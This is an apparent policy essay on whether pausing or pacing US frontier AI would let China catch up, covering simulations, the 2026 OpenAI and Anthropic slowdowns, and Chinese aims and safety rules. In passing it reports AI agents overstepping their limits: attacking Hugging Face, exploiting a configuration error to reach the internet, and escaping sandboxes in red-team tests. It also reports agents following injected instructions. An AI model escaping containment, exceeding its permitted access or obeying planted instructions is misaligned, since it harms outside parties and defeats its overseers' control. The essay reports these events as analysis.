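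How far China would fall back depends on how copying works. Take a lag of seven months behind America's public models, 14 months without copying (the upper end of ChinaTalk's range), and another two months for models that American labs have not released. An extra delay of six months could then have these effects:

| | Months behind the best public American model | Months behind the best unreleased American model |
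|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 7 | 9 |
| After, if copying adds a fixed seven months | 1 | 9 |
| After, if copying closes half the gap to the public models | 4 | 12 |
| After, if China always trails the public models by seven months | 7 | 15 |

The true lead does not shrink in any of these cases, which fits ChinaTalk's view that release delays would probably preserve the lead and might widen it. But in two of them, China would appear to be catching up on public benchmarks. A government that judged the policy by those benchmarks might abandon it while it was working.

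The benefit also depends on how much Chinese labs are still copying. If the countermeasures of autumn 2026 had already stopped distillation, delaying releases would deprive China of much less. ChinaTalk doubts that they stopped it. Resellers on China's grey market sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also offer their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

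A release delay would cost American labs revenue, though according to ChinaTalk the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. The more serious drawback is that a delay would not restrict the most dangerous work. A lab could withhold a model from the public for six months and use it during that time to build the next one. ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. This continued development protects the lead, but it also means the policy does little about recursive self-improvement.

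Others had already suggested that slowing America would slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued in August that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, a newsletter essay from about the same time, asked whether American restraint alone might slow progress worldwide if Chinese progress depends on public American models. Its author called this speculation and called for measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. ChinaTalk's version of the idea is more precise but still needs that measurement.

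### Simulated waiting periods

The AI Futures Project has simulated Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, using a model in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI sooner. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports how much the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

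In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately to find the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |

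The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In a simplified example, each new model would take unaided humans 12 months to develop, and three successive models make research two, three and four times as fast. If a lab can use each model immediately, the models that follow them take six, four and three months to develop, or 13 months in all. If the lab must wait two months before using each one, it starts each project with the previous model, and the projects take 7, 4.7 and 3.5 months, or about 15.2 in all. The three waits total six months but delay the last model by only about 2.2 months. Later milestones slip further because more waits come before them.

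Delaying a single training run has even less effect. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay, with other research continuing, would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has postponed a run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

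These simulations measure delays to American milestones rather than changes in America's lead over China, but the lead can shrink by no more than the delay. If the waiting period delays full automation in America by two months and does not delay China, America's lead at that milestone shrinks by two months. It shrinks by less if China also slows down because it has less to copy. At the white-collar milestone, the loss could be as much as 3.5 to five months, which is at least half of a seven-month lead.

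The same results suggest that the waiting period would improve safety only a little. Amodei hoped in September to gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one.

All these figures are uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on assumptions he calls generous: that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his, because any error in the AI Futures model would affect both. The forecasters also changed their views considerably in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given full automation of AI research a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, he and all his co-forecasters thought it would probably arrive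 in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it.

### How far America could slow

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, this compute provides a larger workforce, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. Parrack concludes that pacing may slow America little or not at all overall, and that a few lost months matter less than they seem to, as long as America keeps the chips it needs to make them up.

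He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If four American companies shared the nine units equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would still have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. But if a pacing rule let each American company use only half its compute to improve its models, the ratio would fall to about 1.1. Complete pooling is unlikely, because Chinese companies need chips to serve their customers. Even so, a rule that seems to reduce the American lead only slightly when one compares the two countries could reduce it much more when one compares the leading projects.

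Parrack also asks what would happen if export controls failed, or if America lost its lead by accident. Such an accident could easily happen, because estimates of the lead made in July 2026 ranged from just over one month to about seven, depending on the test. A government that slowed until its measured lead was two months might already be behind. In practice, Amodei's limit on slowing down would therefore have to be lower than the measured lead by at least the measurement error.

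Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts pacing AI development but not pausing it. He argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume "in a worse position later on". By pacing he means developing AI faster when security and resilience are good enough and slower when acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He had said in an August interview with ChinaTalk, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, that a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might.

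Simple arithmetic doesn't support this distinction. If China keeps moving at the old American pace, a year at half speed shortens America's lead by six months, the same as a six-month halt. The practical difference is that a government can adjust a slowdown as it learns more, whereas a halt of fixed length commits it in advance. In his objection, Leicht also considers only the size of the lead. A country that resumes with a smaller lead but knows how to control its AI systems may be in a better position than when it stopped.

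Leicht's main complaint about pacing is that nobody knows what it means in practice. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has designed a good one. Until someone designs a good one, nobody can give a single figure for how much pacing would reduce the lead.

The AI Futures Project thinks America could not slow down alone for long enough without losing its lead. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so probably requires international coordination.

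### At the self-improvement threshold

A lead of a given number of months represents a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose that full automation lets a lab advance at five times today's pace, and that America reaches this threshold seven months before China. When China gets there, America is ahead by 35 months of progress at today's pace. If America had halted at the threshold for six months, it would have resumed one month before China arrived, and would be ahead by only five months of such progress. The pause shortens the lead by six months, as it would at any other time, but those six months are worth 30 at today's pace. If the halt lasted eight months, China would pass the threshold a month before America resumed.

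The timing of a pause also matters. If America paused two years before the threshold and lost its lead, it might use its larger stock of chips to regain it before full automation, but if it paused at the threshold, it would have no time to do so.

A country with more chips could keep its lead for longer by halting slightly later. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more AI researchers, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Suppose that China is seven months behind when American labs reach full automation, and that full automation makes American labs five times as fast but Chinese labs only twice as fast. If America halts at that threshold, China catches up in seven months. If America works for two more months before halting, it makes what would be ten months of progress at today's pace. China then needs five months to reach the threshold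 and five more to cover the same ground, so it catches up ten months after the halt. Gaining those three extra months requires two months of fully automated AI research, which is what many supporters of a pause most want to prevent.

How much a pause would affect the lead depends on how sharply AI progress accelerates. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, in which the early stages of AI progress take slightly less time than expected and the later stages take much less, because AI does most of the work by then. Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100%, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

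The AI Futures Project now expects full automation of AI research in 2027, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance a little below 50%. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the dates dramatically. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but are less sure how much automation will speed up capabilities. If it sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, as METR's figures imply for Anthropic now, a six-month halt at the threshold would lose about ten months of ordinary progress instead of 30.

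Anthropic treats acceleration as a reason to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months soon. Acceleration could equally be a reason to slow down before the threshold, when a one-month lead still amounts to only about a month of ordinary progress.

### Where the projections rest on judgement

On a common scale, the projections differ mainly because they concern different policies:

| Policy | Months of American lead lost |
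|---|---|
| Halt of 12 months | 6 to 12 |
| Halt of six months | 3 to 6 |
| American labs give up half their compute | About 3 |
| Wait of 60–90 days before using new models for research | Up to 2 by full automation, up to 5 later |
| Wait of 14 days | Up to half a month by full automation, up to 1 later |
| Extra six-month delay to public releases | None, and possibly a gain |

The figures for a halt are easy to calculate from an assumed speed of Chinese progress, but nobody has observed how fast China progresses without new American models to learn from. The estimate for compute depends on how many months of lead a larger stock of chips provides. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage provides one to two years, while the Institute's rule gives 11 months. He also thought that smuggling and stolen advances might keep China's lag to one or two years instead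 of four or five. Since the measured lag has been closer to seven months, he probably overestimated the lead that chips provide or underestimated how well Chinese labs can follow.

The waiting-period figures depend most on how much AI speeds up research, and METR puts Anthropic's overall acceleration at between 1.3 and three times. The claim about release delays depends on whether Chinese labs actually lose access to new models and whether American labs keep the unreleased ones safe from theft.

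None of these calculations includes a deliberate response by the Chinese government. Chinese leaders might see an American pause as an opportunity and concentrate the country's chips on one project, or they might take the danger more seriously and slow down too. Either choice could change the pace of China's AI development more than any of the technical assumptions.

The uncertainty may shrink somewhat in 2027. Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the measures against distillation to affect updates to existing Chinese models first, and the limits on rented chips to affect the large training runs for new flagship models later. If the updates falter while American labs keep advancing, that will suggest copying was adding to China's speed. If Zhipu and Moonshot stay about seven months behind with fewer chips and less to copy, China could probably keep up most of its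 pace during an American pause.

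## The 2026 slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic

No country has halted frontier AI development, so nobody can check the projections against a real case. The closest example was in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work.

### What OpenAI stopped

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided job by job what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

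OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training again, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This halt lasted only 11 days but was broader. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, so its researchers apparently couldn't use its best models during the halt either. During the halt, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found unknown software flaws that let them escape to the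 live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The October restart covered training and internal use but not the release of this model.

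OpenAI was therefore training its best models again by early December, but its new monitoring requires extra computing. In August the company estimated the increase at roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use. By the Institute for Progress's rule, an increase of that size would delay OpenAI by less than a month, even if it applied to everything the company runs.

### What Anthropic stopped

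Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run, the initial stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then. Smaller research projects continue. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. It has also set up restricted computing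 systems to make its model weights harder to steal. A rival with stolen weights could catch up almost at once, so using the delay for security work may protect the American lead.

Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the hold more broadly, as a pause on new advanced models, but says the company has kept releasing new ones. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay. Both the training delay and the release hold were still in effect at the start of December.

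Outsiders cannot verify the training delay. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day the run begins. But it accepts that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

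A longer delay had come earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic kept developing the model during those months but did not release it to the public. The delay may help explain why China looked so close in July. Kimi K3 appeared only 37 days after Fable 5, but Anthropic's staff had been using a model of similar ability since February.

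### What Chinese labs released meanwhile

Chinese labs kept releasing models during these months. The table combines the slowdowns described above with dates from the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Mint and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Period | American slowdowns | Chinese releases |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI's two-week halt and its hold on the largest run; Anthropic's suspension of riskier environments | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max (preview), GLM-5.3 |
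| September | OpenAI's 11-day halt; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| October to late November | Anthropic's delay to pretraining and its hold on some releases | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen 4 |

Kimi K3 was the strongest of these relative to its American rivals at the time. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count. Alibaba's Qwen 4 seems to have pleased users less, and Zhipu delayed its next model.

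None of this suggests that Chinese labs slowed down because American ones had, which fits the premise that rivals would not stop. But it is a poor test of that premise, because nobody had offered the Chinese companies anything in return for stopping, and they had probably begun training several of these models before the American halts.

### The gap before and after

No measure of general ability with unchanged tests covers the whole period from July to December. The available readings come from different measures:

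| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's rank on the Artificial Analysis index | Third (July) | Ninth (mid-September) |
| Best Chinese score below the top score on LiveBench | 6% (June) | 3% (reported in October) |
| Points between the leader and the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index | 3 (1 September) | 18 (27 November, after changes to the tests) |
| Lag of open models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months (AISI, July) | 6–7 months (Barry, autumn, on different tests) |

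Only LiveBench shows China gaining, but Mint reports that just three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese, and high scores on an ageing test can hide a lag of many months. The other readings suggest that the gap grew. However, K3's fall in rank does not show how newer Chinese models rank, and the tests used for the last two rows changed.

The gap probably widened somewhat between July and late November, reaching the five to eight months estimated earlier, and there is no good evidence that it shrank. Even OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, since their new models were among those that pushed K3 down the ranking.

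### Why an effect would be hard to see

OpenAI's two general halts lasted 25 days in total. If all American progress had stopped on those days and China had continued at America's usual pace, China would have gained less than a month. The July estimates of China's lag differed by several months, so a gain of that size would have been too small to detect.

The actual loss was smaller still, because much of the work continued. OpenAI wrote in September that its halt to reinforcement learning "did not halt all research". Anthropic was also slowing down from an unusually high speed, which METR estimated was about twice that of a year earlier.

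Other American companies did not stop either. By mid-September, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both released models that ranked above K3. Their progress limits how much of the American lead can be lost when one company pauses. If the second-best American lab is two months behind the leader and keeps advancing at the same speed, it catches up two months after the leader pauses and then advances the American frontier itself. Even a year-long halt at the leading company would then shorten the American lead by only two months. WSOC-TV cites Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

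Some effects also had no time to appear. A pretraining run that starts in January instead of November can't weaken the models on sale in December. OpenAI's large run was for future versions of Astra. Benchmarks from this autumn therefore can't show how large a setback Anthropic's delay will cause, although Lifland's simulation estimates it at only a few days.

Finally, American policy and the labs' defences were also hindering Chinese labs in the same months. Anthropic strengthened its measures against distillation in October, and the new limits on rented chips took effect on 19 November. Both would tend to widen the gap, and could hide any progress that China made in catching up because of the pauses. But the chip rule explains little of the reading on 27 November, because it had been in force for only eight days and the models being compared had already been released. The distillation defences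 had longer to take effect, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek was struggling with them.

### Two ways to read the episode

Supporters of a slowdown can argue that the American lead survived real restraint. Two of the leading companies stopped some of their most advanced training, and OpenAI shelved a finished model. No Chinese model took first place on a broad index, though Kimi K3 led a coding ranking. OpenAI also used the September halt to find and close routes by which its agents could escape.

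The episode does count against the most extreme form of the objection. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks argued in July, after K3 appeared, that America must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. In August, Zuckerberg warned against losing even a month. OpenAI and Anthropic then lost some weeks without visible harm to the national lead. But Zuckerberg was warning about a policy that would slow American releases generally, whereas in this case the rest of the industry could make up for the lost time.

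An opponent of a pause can answer that nobody tried anything like a national halt. The companies chose what to stop, kept most of their research going and resumed when they judged themselves ready. That description is more accurate, but it also means opponents can't cite the episode as evidence that a longer halt would fail. The episode shows that a rich, competitive industry can absorb a few weeks of partial stoppage at two companies, which is far less than a six-month halt by all of them.

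The companies complain more about losing ground to competitors than about losing it to China. On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September halt, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals. An agreement among American companies could solve much of that problem. But it would also remove the protection that the national lead had in 2026, when other companies kept working if one stopped.

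### What would have counted for the argument

The objection would have gained support if a Chinese model had taken first place on a broad index with unchanged tests while the American companies were holding back, and had kept it after their next releases. K3 was well placed to do this in July, when it ranked third. If it had risen to first by September because OpenAI and Anthropic had released nothing new, the fear of being overtaken would have looked much more justified.

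A smaller effect might show up in a comparison between American companies. If the pauses helped China, Chinese labs should have gained more on OpenAI and Anthropic than on the American labs that kept going. Chip rules hold Chinese labs back relative to every American company, so they would mostly not affect this comparison. Distillation defences would affect it more, because they differ from company to company. A Chinese decision to pool chips or bring training forward in response to the pauses would also have supported the claim that rivals exploit restraint.

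Anthropic's delayed run may be a somewhat better test in 2027, especially if the company extends the delay well beyond January. If the best Chinese developers then gained on Anthropic by about the length of the delay, despite having fewer chips and less to copy, that would be evidence that they can advance at close to full speed when an American leader stops. To threaten the American lead, they would also have to gain on the American companies that had kept training.

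## China's aims and its attitude to AI safety

Chinese labs kept releasing stronger models in 2026 while OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work. The Chinese labs clearly wanted to catch up, but this doesn't show what they or the Chinese government ultimately want from AI. Opponents of a pause usually assume that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence and would build it less safely than America or use it worse. A pause is less risky if Beijing has some other goal, and America has less to lose by coming second if a Chinese victory would be about as good or bad as an American one.

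### The policy record

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the goal aspirational but the commitment to promoting AI unwavering. "Leading" could mean building the most capable models or making the most use of AI, and the government has put more weight on use in its later plans.

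China's main AI plan is "AI Plus", which the State Council announced in August 2025. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six areas as science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration" of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*. Nobody outside the government seems sure what these percentages measure, but China could probably reach them with models well behind the frontier. The science part of the plan also covers automated research and development, which is closer to what worries supporters of a pause.

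Under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which continues this policy, officials are to "deepen and expand" AI Plus. Yang (2026) explains the thinking in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI grows stronger"), an article in a Communist Party magazine. He writes that people want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not a separate "mind". But he also complains that China is good at improving other people's methods and weak at inventing its own, and wants it to move from following to leading.

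Many Western analysts conclude that China's aims for AI differ from America's. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials concentrate on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing favours models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export because it doesn't think the country with the most powerful model will necessarily dominate. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng likewise says that Americans pursue the singularity like divine enlightenment, while China builds specialised systems that bring tangible returns.

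But China may have chosen this course partly because it lacks chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the choice to both industry constraints and government policy. If China is spreading AI widely because it can't carry out the largest training runs, it might change course once it can. Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI*, adds that the two aims support each other. More capable models are useful in more factories and offices, so even a government that cared only about adoption would want its labs to keep improving them.

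Johnson (2025), in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that Beijing has long aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He thinks Xi Jinping's early emphasis on theoretical leadership and control of key technologies presupposed this ambition, although Xi didn't use the term AGI. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson finds that Xi gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and wide use.

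Johnson is probably right that Beijing cares about the AI frontier. But it is risky to infer a goal from a term that Xi avoided, and AGI is not the same as superintelligence. A government could want AI that can do any factory or office job without wanting AI that can outthink the government.

### What the labs want

The heads of Chinese labs talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) much more openly than officials do. ChatGPT persuaded Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek that language models and AGI were a good bet, according to AI Under Heaven. Tang Jie of Zhipu says that Chinese researchers have mostly made models more efficient and must now raise the "intelligence ceiling". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

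Some labs also want AI to improve itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Even so, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, though his company sells computing power and so also has a commercial reason to promise ever more powerful AI.

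The labs' ambitions matter even if Beijing doesn't share them. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that officials do not fully control Chinese companies, and that leading scientists help shape policy. A lab could therefore pursue self-improving AI with government support that officials intended for industrial use. But it would have limited means. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

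### Whether Beijing would change course

Beijing has reacted quickly to falling behind before. In early 2024, many Chinese companies were relying on Llama, a free model from Meta. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*, reports that one leading AI company took calls from ten government agencies in a single month that spring, all urging it to build Chinese models. The government also relaxed regulations, provided funding and hurried to install computing power. It might do the same for superintelligence if its leaders believed it was close and would be decisive.

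The government is also preparing infrastructure that would make it easier to concentrate China's chips on one project. The *Journal* describes a plan to connect hundreds of data centres into a shared pool of computing by 2028, and Osaji writes that the new five-year plan centralises control over where companies build data centres. These measures would also help to spread AI through the economy, and they could equally help Beijing to enforce a halt.

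However, the Party fears losing control at home and tolerates no rival source of power, which gives it a selfish reason to fear AI that it can't command. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* explains that the Party regards society as inherently unstable, a belief that the protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union reinforced. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* suggests that the party-state may not tolerate the disruption AI brings, although it notes signs that leaders may loosen control.

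This fear might not hold China back if its leaders thought the United States was about to succeed. The *Journal* reports a conviction in Beijing that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. A leader who believed this might accept a risky Chinese system rather than submit to an American one.

Beijing seems to want to stay near the frontier of AI, but the evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence is weak. A state determined to win that race would probably pool its best chips, buy as many foreign ones as it could and keep its strongest models secret. In 2026, China's chips were still spread across dozens of developers, Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, and labs published the weights of most of their leading models. China could still have a secret programme, but its shortage of chips would limit the programme's size.

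An American pause could change China's approach to AI. At present, Chinese leaders can leave the most expensive and dangerous experiments to American labs and copy what works. If the American labs stopped, China would soon have nobody to follow, and its leaders would have to decide whether to go first. Their restraint so far is weak evidence of what they would choose, because they haven't yet faced that decision.

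### Chinese rules and official warnings

Chinese officials now describe loss of control in terms Western safety researchers would recognise. In 2025, China's cyberspace regulator warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The regulator added in a 2026 update that AI is increasingly capable of deception, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

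These warnings have become stronger. Sheehan (2024), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on who should take the blame. Zhong wrote that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. In November the journal itself carried a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk that he had seen in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

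Neither article calls for a slowdown. Zhong insists that China must not respond to the risk by refusing to develop AI. He also blames the Hugging Face attack partly on America's market-led approach. He asks leading companies to proceed prudently and to set clear limits on what AI agents may decide, which is close to what many American companies say they already do.

State security minister Chen Yixin gave one of the most detailed official accounts of AI's dangers on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* finds no sign that he timed it as a response to the essay. Chen's greatest concern was that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and divide society. He also warned about AI that finds and exploits software flaws, and about foreign spies who use AI to collect secrets.

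Chen wanted the government to quickly build a system to prevent and control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. But in Cowhig's translation, he calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the Chinese intelligence services, proposed using AI to detect threats across the country. He said technology was advancing faster than institutions, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), and asked for faster legislation, but he did not suggest slowing the technology.

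China's binding rules go further than American federal law in some respects. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies must arrange a security assessment and register their algorithms before they release many kinds of public chatbot. The chatbots' output must also reflect "core socialist values". But the measures exempt systems that a developer doesn't offer to the public. A lab could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking the rules, and internal use is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

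Political control and technical safety overlap only partly. A government that is used to inspecting companies and shutting down services could act quickly against a dangerous project if it recognised the danger. But training a chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects doesn't make it honest with its developers, and engineers in a system that punishes people for bad news may hesitate to report a failure.

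### How carefully Chinese labs work

The available tests show that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. In the test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests. In 2025, CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the malicious instructions. These results show that DeepSeek did less to prevent misuse, but they don't measure whether it could keep a superintelligence under control.

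In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu an F, while Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. By December, the Chinese companies had risen to the D range, close to Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Institute acknowledged that its index favors voluntary policies and disclosure, which are less common in China, where companies rely more on government rules. Still, the grades suggest that the best American company is about as far ahead of the worst American ones as it is of the Chinese ones. Whether China would build AI less safely therefore depends partly on which American company is used for comparison.

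Chinese scientists do a good deal of safety research. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that surveys the field, reported in 2025 that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In July 2026, the researcher Zeng Yi told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction "has always existed", according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

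It is harder to tell how much the labs share this concern. Mint reports that some engineers at leading Chinese companies see the apocalypse as a "first-world problem" because their models still trail American ones. Qian told Mint that people at American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because they work with more advanced systems, and that Chinese researchers are less used to evaluating effects on society. If she is right, Chinese labs may become more careful as their models improve, but they would also have less experience of handling dangerous behaviour when they first encountered it.

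The known cases of AI agents attacking outside organisations in 2026 came from American labs. This weakens the assumption that American labs would handle the most dangerous work safely if they kept the lead. It doesn't show that Chinese labs are safer, since American models were more capable and their developers published detailed reports.

China's preference for open-weight models creates another risk. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it if a serious flaw appears, as it could if the model ran only on the company's own servers. If open Chinese models caught up with the best American models during a pause, dangerous abilities could spread to criminals and other states without Beijing intending it.

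### "A Cold War playbook"

Beijing responded with hostility to American calls for a slowdown. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The commerce ministry described the essay as further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

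In interviews with *Global Times*, Chinese researchers gave more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but was openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Xiang's objection is reasonable from China's point of view. Amodei's plan includes denying China chips, so a Chinese leader who accepted it would help keep China behind for longer. Amodei could reply that democracies can't safely slow down without some such protection. But his plan gave Beijing little reason to slow down too, so we can infer little from the plan's rejection about how China would respond to an offer of equal restraint.

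Chinese leaders have continued to support cooperation in general terms. Wang Yi, the country's top diplomat, said in October that China and the United States should jointly discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November Xi told Trump that they should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Neither Wang nor Xi offered to slow Chinese development. Chinese officials may have seen little reason to make such an offer to Trump, who said he would not let anyone "stifle" AI.

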